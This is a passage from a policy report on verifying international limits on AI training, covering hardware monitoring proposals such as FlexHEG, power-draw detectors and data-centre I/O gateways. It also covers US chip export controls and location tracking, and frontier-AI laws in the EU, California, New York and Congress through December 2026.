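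"Flexible" means that the parties could update the rules after the chips had left the factory. A fixed limit built into the hardware would soon be out of date because training methods change quickly. The secure processor could count FLOP under one rule and later apply another. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that the processor could record hashes of the training data and help prove that a developer had not performed certain operations, without showing inspectors the data.

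The ability to change the rules also worries chip buyers, because whoever holds it might be able to switch off a rival's data centres. One proposed safeguard is to require several parties to approve each change or enforcement action. The processor could also report violations but have no power to stop the work, which would make it easier to accept but leave the response to governments.

In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers making a serious effort could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. The April 2026 survey still classed FlexHEG's verification functions as requiring research and development.

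### What existing hardware can and cannot show

Harack and colleagues compare agreements that governments could verify today with those they might verify after five years of serious effort. Existing methods are good enough to verify projects in which countries pool resources, because a shared institution can show its members what it is doing. Countries can also check some transfers of chips or knowledge, if the sender accepts the risk of later misuse.

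Existing methods cannot verify rules on what data centres compute, but Harack and colleagues rate such rules as verifiable after the five years. One scheme would need simple, single-purpose verification hardware in data centres. It would also need a data centre that both sides had checked, where they could run confidential tests. Detailed rules for AI in weapons would remain hard to verify, because the devices move around and armed forces will not want to reveal how the devices work.

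Their forecast assumes unfavourable conditions: developers will be able to spread training over distant sites at little cost, algorithms will improve quickly, and inspections will have to cover secret military and intelligence work. The politics are less certain. Five years of effort can produce devices and procedures, but governments still have to let foreign inspectors put them in place.

### Tests and designs from 2026

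Some of the first measurements were of electric current. According to Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used it to tell training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for model families their software had not seen. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings from the chip itself and reached 98% on nine types of processor. In both studies, detection dropped against some disguises the software had not learned. It fell to 43% in one case for Rahman and Tajdari, and to between 48% and 88% for Gargiulo and Kulp, who brought it back to at least 98% with an additional test.

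Kimpson took the opposite approach, training software only on permitted work so that it would raise an alarm at anything else. He clamped a sensor around a power cable of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, ran a small language model or trained one. An inspector using this method needs temporary access to record the permitted work, but never sees the code, weights or data.

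The software flagged at least 99.9% of five-second samples of training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among ordinary use of the model, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of permitted work.

That result would be excellent for a single chip, but at the same rate a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could look for simultaneous alarms on thousands of chips, since a large training run would trigger many together, but Kimpson did not test this. The rate is also uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm. His model had 168 million weights, far fewer than frontier models have, and the simulated cheat did not adapt to the detector.

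The weak point was the recording of permitted work. When it omitted idle time, the monitor raised an alarm for 99.97% of the chip's idle time, so the fault was obvious. Some other errors in the recording made the monitor miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors can test for this by running work they know to be training. One faulty monitor flagged only 0.17% of that work, while the working version flagged 100%. However, Kimpson found that this test did not expose every kind of corruption. Inspectors would therefore have to control how they make the recording as carefully as they control the sensor.

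*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the edge of the data centre instead of each chip. All traffic in or out would pass through a gateway that hashes it. The inspectors would keep the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. The inspectors could later challenge any record, and the operator would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which would replay the declared work.

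Neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other. A passive splitter would divide the light in the optical cable that carries the hashes, so the operator could see exactly what the inspectors received. The gateway would rewrite parts of each message that could carry a hidden signal, using random numbers that both sides helped to generate. This would make it much harder to smuggle out results, if the operator tried, or secrets, if the inspectors did.

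Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of detecting false records if 0.1% of records were false. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts. Their paper describes a design, so the design's reliability at full scale is still unknown.

The gateway is meant to prevent an operator who secretly trains a model from getting the results out unnoticed, though it does not stop the training itself. If the operator ran the secret model for customers from inside the building, the model's answers would also pass through the gateway, and a replay with the declared model should fail to reproduce them. This depends on accurate replay and on guards who make sure that there are no other cables, radio links or removable disks.

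### What the methods can still miss

An undeclared data centre has no sensors, gateway or inspectors. Satellite images and public records may help find one, but Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable, and the narrow supply chain makes this easier. Inspectors would still need to account for chips sold before tracking began.

A government might also hide a forbidden run by splitting it across several small sites and accepting slower training. The 29,000 chips in the earlier example would fit into six sites of 5,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors may have to cover even fairly small data centres, which raises the cost and brings more harmless work under inspection. Human sources could still help, because using more sites usually means more people know about the run.

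An operator might also disguise training as ordinary use of a model. Reinforcement learning already looks partly like ordinary use, because the model produces large numbers of answers during training. Kimpson's results are encouraging, but his experiments covered a few forms of training on one small model.

Finally, someone may tamper with the equipment. In many designs, a chip or sensor signs its records with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could forge the records. Seals, cameras and random inspections make tampering harder. The side that receives the monitoring devices also needs to inspect them, since a hostile government could build in a way to spy on or sabotage the data centre.

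Better algorithms make all these problems worse because they reduce the compute a violation needs, eventually perhaps to less than the inspectors' margin of error. Baker and colleagues hope verification can give governments time to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap, but they don't expect it to hold back a given capability for ever.

### What a national regulator could use first

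Most of these methods can also help enforce domestic law, which is an easier task. MIRI points out that companies are generally less hostile than foreign states and less willing to break the law, so some of the equipment would be more than a domestic regulator needs.

A regulator could start by requiring developers to keep training transcripts and hashes of saved weights, protecting employees who report violations, and comparing the transcripts with cloud companies' records of chip use. It could then replay random segments of training on a government cluster. The 1,000 H100s in the earlier example would cost $30 million at $30,000 each, not including the building, power and staff. Developers could also volunteer a few racks for trials of sensors or gateways.

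Some of this national work would carry over to an agreement with a rival country. Both sides could use the same record formats, sampling rules and sensor designs, and a national trial would show how often honest companies set off false alarms. A government could also give a rival hashes of its developers' records before any agreement existed. The hashes would reveal nothing at the time and would not prove that the records were complete, but they would make it hard to rewrite the records later without being detected.

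Other governments would find national checks harder to trust. An American regulator can rely on Nvidia's firmware, order a company to produce documents and prosecute managers who lie. A Chinese inspector would have little reason to believe any of these sources, and an American inspector would have the same doubts about Huawei. Baker and colleagues warn that in the international case the chip designer, manufacturer, cloud company and developer may all be helping their government to cheat. A national system that relies on those companies could work well for years and still give a rival government very little evidence it could trust.

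If a regulator hopes to use its tools abroad later, it makes sense to build them for a distrustful partner from the start, with open designs that foreign experts can take apart. Baker and colleagues recommend running pilot programmes, then having the best available security experts attack the equipment, and only then mass-producing it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses that even quick measures against large training runs would take about a year to put in place. A government that waited for an agreement before starting would have no tested equipment to offer, whereas domestic trials would at least let it show its rival how the equipment performed.

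## Chip export controls and chip tracking, 2022 to December 2026

Most equipment for checking what chips compute is still a laboratory prototype or a proposal. Export controls, national laws that ban or license the sale of listed goods abroad, already operate on a large scale. The United States introduced its chip controls to limit China's military capabilities and was not seeking an agreement on AI. The controls are still relevant to the staged approach because they have made officials define AI chips numerically, ask who ultimately uses them and, more recently, consider how to check where they are.

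### How the United States defined an AI chip

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, began requiring licences for sales to China of advanced AI chips, computers containing them and certain equipment for making advanced chips. A year later, BIS said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that the controls aimed to limit weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance. These are reasons to hold back a particular country regardless of how carefully its developers work.

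The first version of the controls covered a chip only if it calculated fast and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia responded by legally selling Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with slower links. In October 2023 BIS replaced the link speed test with other measures, including "performance density", which relates a chip's speed to its size. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the revision also extended licensing to 43 countries to stop buyers from passing chips on to China.

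The main unit since then has been total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. That is more than three times 4,800, the level at which the 2023 rule covers a data-centre chip regardless of its density. Later rules used the same unit to set quotas for countries and limits for data centres.

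In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory.

### Allied limits on chipmaking equipment

The United States first imposed the controls alone. *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries*, a legal article on Mondaq, predicted that their long-term effect would depend largely on whether the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan adopted similar ones. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands, which had already kept ASML's EUV machines out of China, began requiring licences for some of the company's older lithography systems in September. When BIS revised its own equipment list that October, it apparently tried to match the Japanese and Dutch limits.

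One country regulated first, two others followed, and the first then adjusted its rules to fit theirs. This sequence is close to what the staged approach predicts, but all three countries were allies, and the country they were restricting had no say in the rules.

Washington also put pressure on allies through its "foreign direct product" rules, which claim US authority over goods made entirely abroad if they depend on American designs, software or tools. The December 2024 revision extended the rules to foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American chip. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* notes that this covers virtually every such machine in the world, since BIS presumes that they all contain one. Japan and the Netherlands were exempt from the main new restriction because they had their own controls, so allies could either regulate their toolmakers themselves or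 have Washington do it.

### The diffusion rule of January 2025

By 2024 officials were worried about chips reaching Chinese companies through other countries. That October BIS started an approval scheme for foreign data centres. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that an operator might have to describe its customers and security measures, and that its host government had to assure the US government that the technology would be safe and secure. An approved operator could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The scheme resembled jurisdictional certification, except that the US government alone set the standard and decided who met it.

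The Biden administration extended the idea to the whole world a week before it left office. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere abroad, then relaxed or tightened the requirement for three groups of countries:

- Eighteen close allies had almost unrestricted access.
- China, Russia, Iran and other arms-embargoed countries had none.
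- Everyone else received a national quota of 790 million TPP up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

The middle group included India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). A company based in one of these countries could meet security conditions to earn a certificate, which gave it access to more than six times its entire country's quota. Companies from the allied group could get a broader authorisation, but had to keep at least three quarters of their AI computing power within that group and notify BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries.

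The rule also covered model weights. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Biden's 2023 order had used the same threshold for its reporting requirement.

The US rule came closer than any other government measure has to the supplier agreements that Belfield and O'Keefe proposed, in which countries that accept conditions get more chips. A government could double its quota by aligning its export controls, energy policy and technology security with those of the United States. But the conditions dealt mainly with theft and diversion, and had little to do with how safely anyone trained a model. The United States also wrote the rule alone. Poland was subject to a quota and its neighbour Germany was not, although both belong to NATO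 and the European Union.

Companies were due to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025, but days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and from American partners. The rule formally remained in place, unenforced, for another 18 months, so there is no evidence on whether quotas would have led countries to join a common system or turn to other suppliers.

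### Selling the H200 to China

The US then loosened its controls on China itself. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has the H100's processing speed and more memory. On 15 January 2026 BIS began reviewing licence applications for such exports case by case, having previously presumed that it would refuse them (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026).

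The exporter had to certify that American customers had enough of the product and that making more for China would not take factory capacity from them. The buyer had to show adequate security, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also capped shipments to China at half the volume sold in the United States and required checks on remote users. The chips had to enter the country for testing, so a 25% tariff on the same class of chips gave the government a share of the proceeds.

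All these conditions applied to exporters and their customers, and none required the Chinese government to regulate its developers. The United States therefore gave up part of its restriction without seeking anything on AI safety in return.

The journalist Maggie Eastland reported in the Business Standard that by November Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China and had told investors to expect no revenue from the country. Nvidia had still earned $2.4 billion in the region from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

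### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could still rent them in data centres abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips because data centres there served customers in China. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, the industry analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese firms such as ByteDance, which owns TikTok. BIS had long advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

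BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, reverses that position for AI chips. (The rule uses the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as a presidential order now requires.) An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS will decide applications case by case.

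In H100s, the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

At the useful speed assumed in earlier examples, 760 H100s could complete a training run of about 2.6 x 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take them more than ten years. The limit lets Chinese companies run models and train modest ones, but rules out a frontier training run at a single site. Separate data centres count as one if their operators link them to share work. A company might still rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected operators, but it would have to train over slow links.

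The rule still applies after the chips are exported. An operator whose business with Chinese companies later exceeds the limit also needs a licence, even if another company imported the hardware. Exporters have to find out how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre won't say, the law presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Systems used only to recommend products or content are exempt, provided the exporter reports them.

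According to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), shipments to about 40 countries and to Chinese-owned companies anywhere required licences before November. The rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent can still receive chips there without a licence if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter controls.

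The new rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would expressly let it control access to chips through cloud services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Congress has not passed the bill, and doubts whether existing law supports every part of the rule.

BIS also claims that an older rule against exporting chips "for an entity" based in China already applied when a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It tells companies that broke this rule to report themselves. The National Law Review ridicules the claim that the ban had existed since 2023 without anyone noticing. A regulator that reinterprets its past rules like this may get fewer voluntary disclosures, because companies can't be sure that business permitted today will stay permitted.

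Biden's 2023 order would have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models. The November rule instead concerns how much computing power a data centre supplies to companies from particular countries. To work this out, operators need records of ownership and capacity that a later agreement could use.

### How many chips get through, and how much the controls slow China

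Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken to China. CNAS estimated in 2025 that they took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That median is nearly five times the 29,000 chips in the worked example of a 10^26 FLOP run, although smuggled chips go to many buyers and few would end up in one cluster.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At $30,000 each, that would be about 33,000 chips. Prosecutors have proved much less. A case the Justice Department announced in December 2025 involved about $160 million of H100s and H200s, or roughly 5,000 chips at that price. Court cases cover only smugglers who were caught, and the larger estimates rely on assumptions about a hidden market, so the true figure could be far from any of them.

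The controls have had a clearer effect on Chinese companies' hardware than on their models. The companies' known share of the world's AI compute was just over 5% at the end of 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He was defending the policy, and some industry analysts expected Huawei to make considerably more. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on chips, not money.

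DeepSeek nevertheless produced a strong model that December. According to its technical report, it trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, the chips Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American rule. The model uses 37 billion weights for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb for training compute gives:

6 x 3.7 x 10^10 x 1.48 x 10^13 ≈ 3.3 x 10^24 FLOP

This is about a sixth of the compute Belfield gives for GPT-4, yet in DeepSeek's own tests the model was comparable to OpenAI's newer GPT-4o. Repeating the run on the 760 rented H100s that the November rule allows would take a little over four months.

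Epoch AI has estimated that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The difference in hardware might suggest a longer delay, because the five American hyperscalers own about 14 times as much AI compute as Chinese companies do. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a developer with a fourteenth of its rival's compute would be about 20 months behind. The comparison is crude because the totals include chips that are not used for training, but efficient algorithms, rented chips, smuggling and distillation have probably all helped Chinese developers keep up.

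It is hard to say how much of the seven months is due to the controls. Chinese developers might have trailed anyway, and they stockpiled chips before each new rule took effect, which delayed the rules' impact. The estimates are consistent with the controls setting China back by anywhere from a few months to more than a year.

### How a chip can prove where it is

A chip could help expose smuggling by reporting its location. It need not rely on satellite positioning, which works badly indoors and which a smuggler could fake. A common proposal uses the time a message takes to reach the chip and come back:

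1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of the speed of light in empty space. The chip's greatest possible distance is therefore:

distance in km = 200 x round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2

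If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be in Malaysia or much of Indonesia, but not in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away.

Delays can make a chip seem farther away but never nearer. A smuggler in Shenzhen can't fool the server by relaying its messages through a computer in Singapore, because the messages still have to travel to the chip and back. But radio signals and some new types of fibre carry data at close to 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would take a 10-millisecond round trip to mean that the chip could be up to 1,500 km away.

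The method works less well near a border. Taipei is about 250 km from the Chinese city of Fuzhou, so a server in Taipei would need an answer within 2.5 milliseconds to rule Fuzhou out. Each millisecond the chip takes to sign the number adds 100 km to the possible distance. Confirming that a chip is in one particular building would require a very fast chip and a server close by.

A quick reply shows where the key is, so someone who extracts the key from a chip in Shenzhen can use a cheap computer in Singapore to answer for it. A slow or missing reply proves very little, because the chip may be switched off, broken or on a network with no outside connection. Officials would have to investigate, and with millions of chips, even a small failure rate would produce many cases.

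Location checks also don't show who is using a chip or what they are using it for. A Chinese company could rent a chip in Malaysia to train a model, and the chip would still pass every check. Only customer records or workload verification could reveal that. The checks also wouldn't find Huawei's chips or older Nvidia chips that lack the necessary software.

### The Chip Security Act

A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to verify whether exported AI chips have gone to a forbidden country. The department could choose location signals, inspections, or attestations, in which companies declare where their chips are.

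The options differ greatly in strength. Inspectors can check offline chips without relying on Nvidia's software, but the bill calls for "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, since an operator who knows the date can prepare. An attestation costs little, and a smuggler can sign one as easily as an honest company, although a false statement may make a later prosecution simpler. Signals allow daily checks, within the limits of the method.

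Rehman also compares the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 with the original from May 2025. The last column assumes that the bill becomes law in December 2026.

| Requirement | May 2025 bill | March 2026 version | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips have a first security mechanism | Within 180 days | Within one year | December 2027 |
| Companies must report possible diversion or tampering | Rule within 180 days | Rule within one year | December 2027 |
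| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | December 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms become compulsory | Commerce must require suitable ones | Commerce may require them, within two years of its assessment | December 2030 |

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives told him in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays Foster's interview with MIT Technology Review, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

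Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection alone would be weak evidence, but Nvidia's own products support it to some extent. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country they are in. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use the software outside the United States. Eastland reports that the software can track processors for American government audits. Locating a cooperative customer's chips is therefore feasible. It is less clear whether the software would still work if a smuggler tried to disable or deceive it, but pilot projects could test this before the deadlines.

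### The AI Overwatch and Match Acts

The AI Overwatch Act would block the sale of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress more oversight of exports. The White House added provisions against Chinese use of American chips in overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. If these provisions survive, they could strengthen the legal basis for the November rule.

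The Match Act covers chipmaking equipment. American officials would first negotiate with key allies to align restrictions. After that period, the administration would have to impose controls directly on foreign companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. An earlier version would have banned these companies from servicing restricted machines already in China, while the current version would require them to get American permission. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The threatened controls put that revenue at risk, which gives the Dutch government a good reason to resist them.

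Congress has been attaching the three bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence law that it has passed every year for half a century. The House approved its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that in mid-October only a committee had passed the Senate's version. Support for the chip bills grew in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned for 11 days amid a scandal that drew attention to Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under investigation for export violations.

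On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve including all three. Eastland's sources said the bills had changed little in the negotiations. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text and neither chamber had held its final vote. Late changes are possible. In 2025 Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure removed from the defence bill. That measure, the GAIN AI Act, would have given American buyers first claim on chips before companies could sell them to China.

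### Leverage for an agreement, or a push towards Chinese chips

These measures include much of what supporters of the staged approach want. Officials have a common unit for chips, exporters must ask who owns a data centre's customers, and suppliers send monthly reports on some shipments. The Chip Security Act would also allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory because it could help verify a treaty. Other countries have begun to collect data too. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

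An export register would show only where American chips are abroad, but Chinese negotiators would mainly want to know about the much larger number inside the United States. American negotiators would likewise want to know about Huawei's chips in China. Foster plans a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced AI chips, with the licence checked before a chip could connect. If the bill also covered chips in the United States, it would produce a more useful register than any export rule.

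The controls also give the United States bargaining power. In 2025 BIS began applying its restrictions on listed companies to firms those companies own, then suspended the change less than two months later because of trade negotiations with China (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls*, 2026). It extended the suspension in November 2026. China evidently values relief from some controls, but the United States has used that relief to bargain over trade.

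Chip export controls would encourage other countries to regulate AI only if access to chips depended on how a country regulates it. The present rules depend mostly on where a company has its headquarters, and a Chinese developer can't get more chips by testing its models or accepting inspectors. The AI Overwatch Act would make it harder still to offer chips in exchange for regulation, because the president could not promise Blackwell chips while the ban lasted unless Congress added an exception for countries that join an agreement.

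Critics of the controls think they also weaken this leverage over time by pushing China to make its own chips. Huawei overtook Nvidia in China in 2025, which supports their view. But the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* traces China's official goal of leading every part of the semiconductor industry by 2030 to a 2014 policy, eight years before the first AI chip controls. The controls have probably sped up a programme that would have gone ahead anyway, and the equipment limits have made it harder to carry out.

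Chip tracking also creates a problem of trust. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a slower chip for the Chinese market, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Beijing has since denounced all three bills as attempts to turn trade and technology into weapons. If China comes to associate location checks with American enforcement, it may reject them in an agreement, even if both sides have inspected the servers and software used.

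The Match Act's stricter limits on chipmaking equipment would preserve American leverage by keeping China dependent on foreign chips for longer, but they would also give Beijing more reason to see any American proposal on AI as part of the same effort to restrict China. Washington has not offered to ease the limits in return for verified limits on AI training, which would test whether the leverage works.

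## National rules for frontier developers, 2025 and 2026

Export controls have given American officials a fair amount of information about AI chips abroad, but the officials know much less about what American companies train at home. By early December 2026, the European Union and California had binding rules in force for frontier developers. New York and Illinois had passed laws with duties that had not yet taken effect, Congress was considering several bills, and the White House relied on promises from the companies. China had binding rules on AI services but few on training.

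### The European Union

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026. Providers must record how much compute and time training took and give the Commission this information on request. Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP also have "systemic risk" duties, which include protecting the models against theft.

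Article 52 of the Act comes close to requiring advance notice of a training run. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the compute threshold or learning that it will, and the Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before the main run begins. The provider doesn't have to wait for a reply before it starts training.

Many of the leading developers have chosen to comply through a code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, so it has to show compliance another way. Signatories agree to run lighter tests at set points during development, for example after using a certain amount of compute, and in most cases to bring in outside evaluators before release. They also accept deadlines for reporting incidents, such as two days for serious disruption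 of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

These powers depend on access to the European market. The Act exempts research and development before a model goes on sale, and anything built only for military or national security purposes. The Commission could keep a dangerous model out of Europe, but it couldn't stop the developer from training it in Texas and using it internally.

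### California, New York and Illinois

After Newsom vetoed Scott Wiener's SB 1047, Wiener wrote a narrower bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning. These companies must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also tell California's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

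Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For comparison, a 100-day training run at SB 1047's $100 million threshold would cost an average of $1 million a day.

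SB 53 requires no outside audit and sets no minimum standard for the framework, so a company could promise little and keep its promise.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to SB 53, with the same thresholds for compute and revenue. It has a stricter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring outside audits from 2028.

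The Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones.

In February 2026 the White House told Utah's senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a Republican bill with a 10^26 threshold. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, told a panel on 1 December that he would bring it back.

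An executive order can't cancel state laws, and Congress has been reluctant to cancel them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. But the US Constitution forbids states to make treaties, so even very good regulation in California could help with an international agreement only through the federal government. California's SB 53 allows state officials to pass incident reports to the federal government.

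### Federal requests and voluntary promises

By early June 2026 President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary reviews of frontier models and rejects mandatory licensing. Mitchell reports in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* that, under the order, the government asks some companies for 30 days to examine a model before release. The government can't use the order to block a release, even if the review goes badly.

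The White House Accord followed in September. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) lists the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia as signatories alongside Trump. The accord is voluntary and deals mainly with internal and external auditors who would assess safety. It leaves room for later regulation, though Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

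Voluntary reviews can teach officials how to test models and companies what to expect. But they are poor evidence for a foreign government, because a company can stop cooperating when it has something to hide.

Making the reviews compulsory would not necessarily solve this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework built around mandatory pre-release testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. Under this framework, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The rule's effectiveness would therefore depend on CAISI having enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

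### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), began as the catastrophic risk part of a 269-page draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that they split the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the right committee. They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December.

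The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers, and each adds to the duties of the one below.

| Tier | Who falls into it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each model by its release; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending in the past 36 months | Follow a public safety framework that meets federal minimums; hire an auditor every year; register; report quarterly on risks from internal use |
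| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion in the same period | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

The upper tiers apply only to developers that meet both a revenue and a spending threshold, so a well-funded laboratory that trains a frontier model but sells nothing would avoid the framework, audit and registration requirements. It would still have to report incidents.

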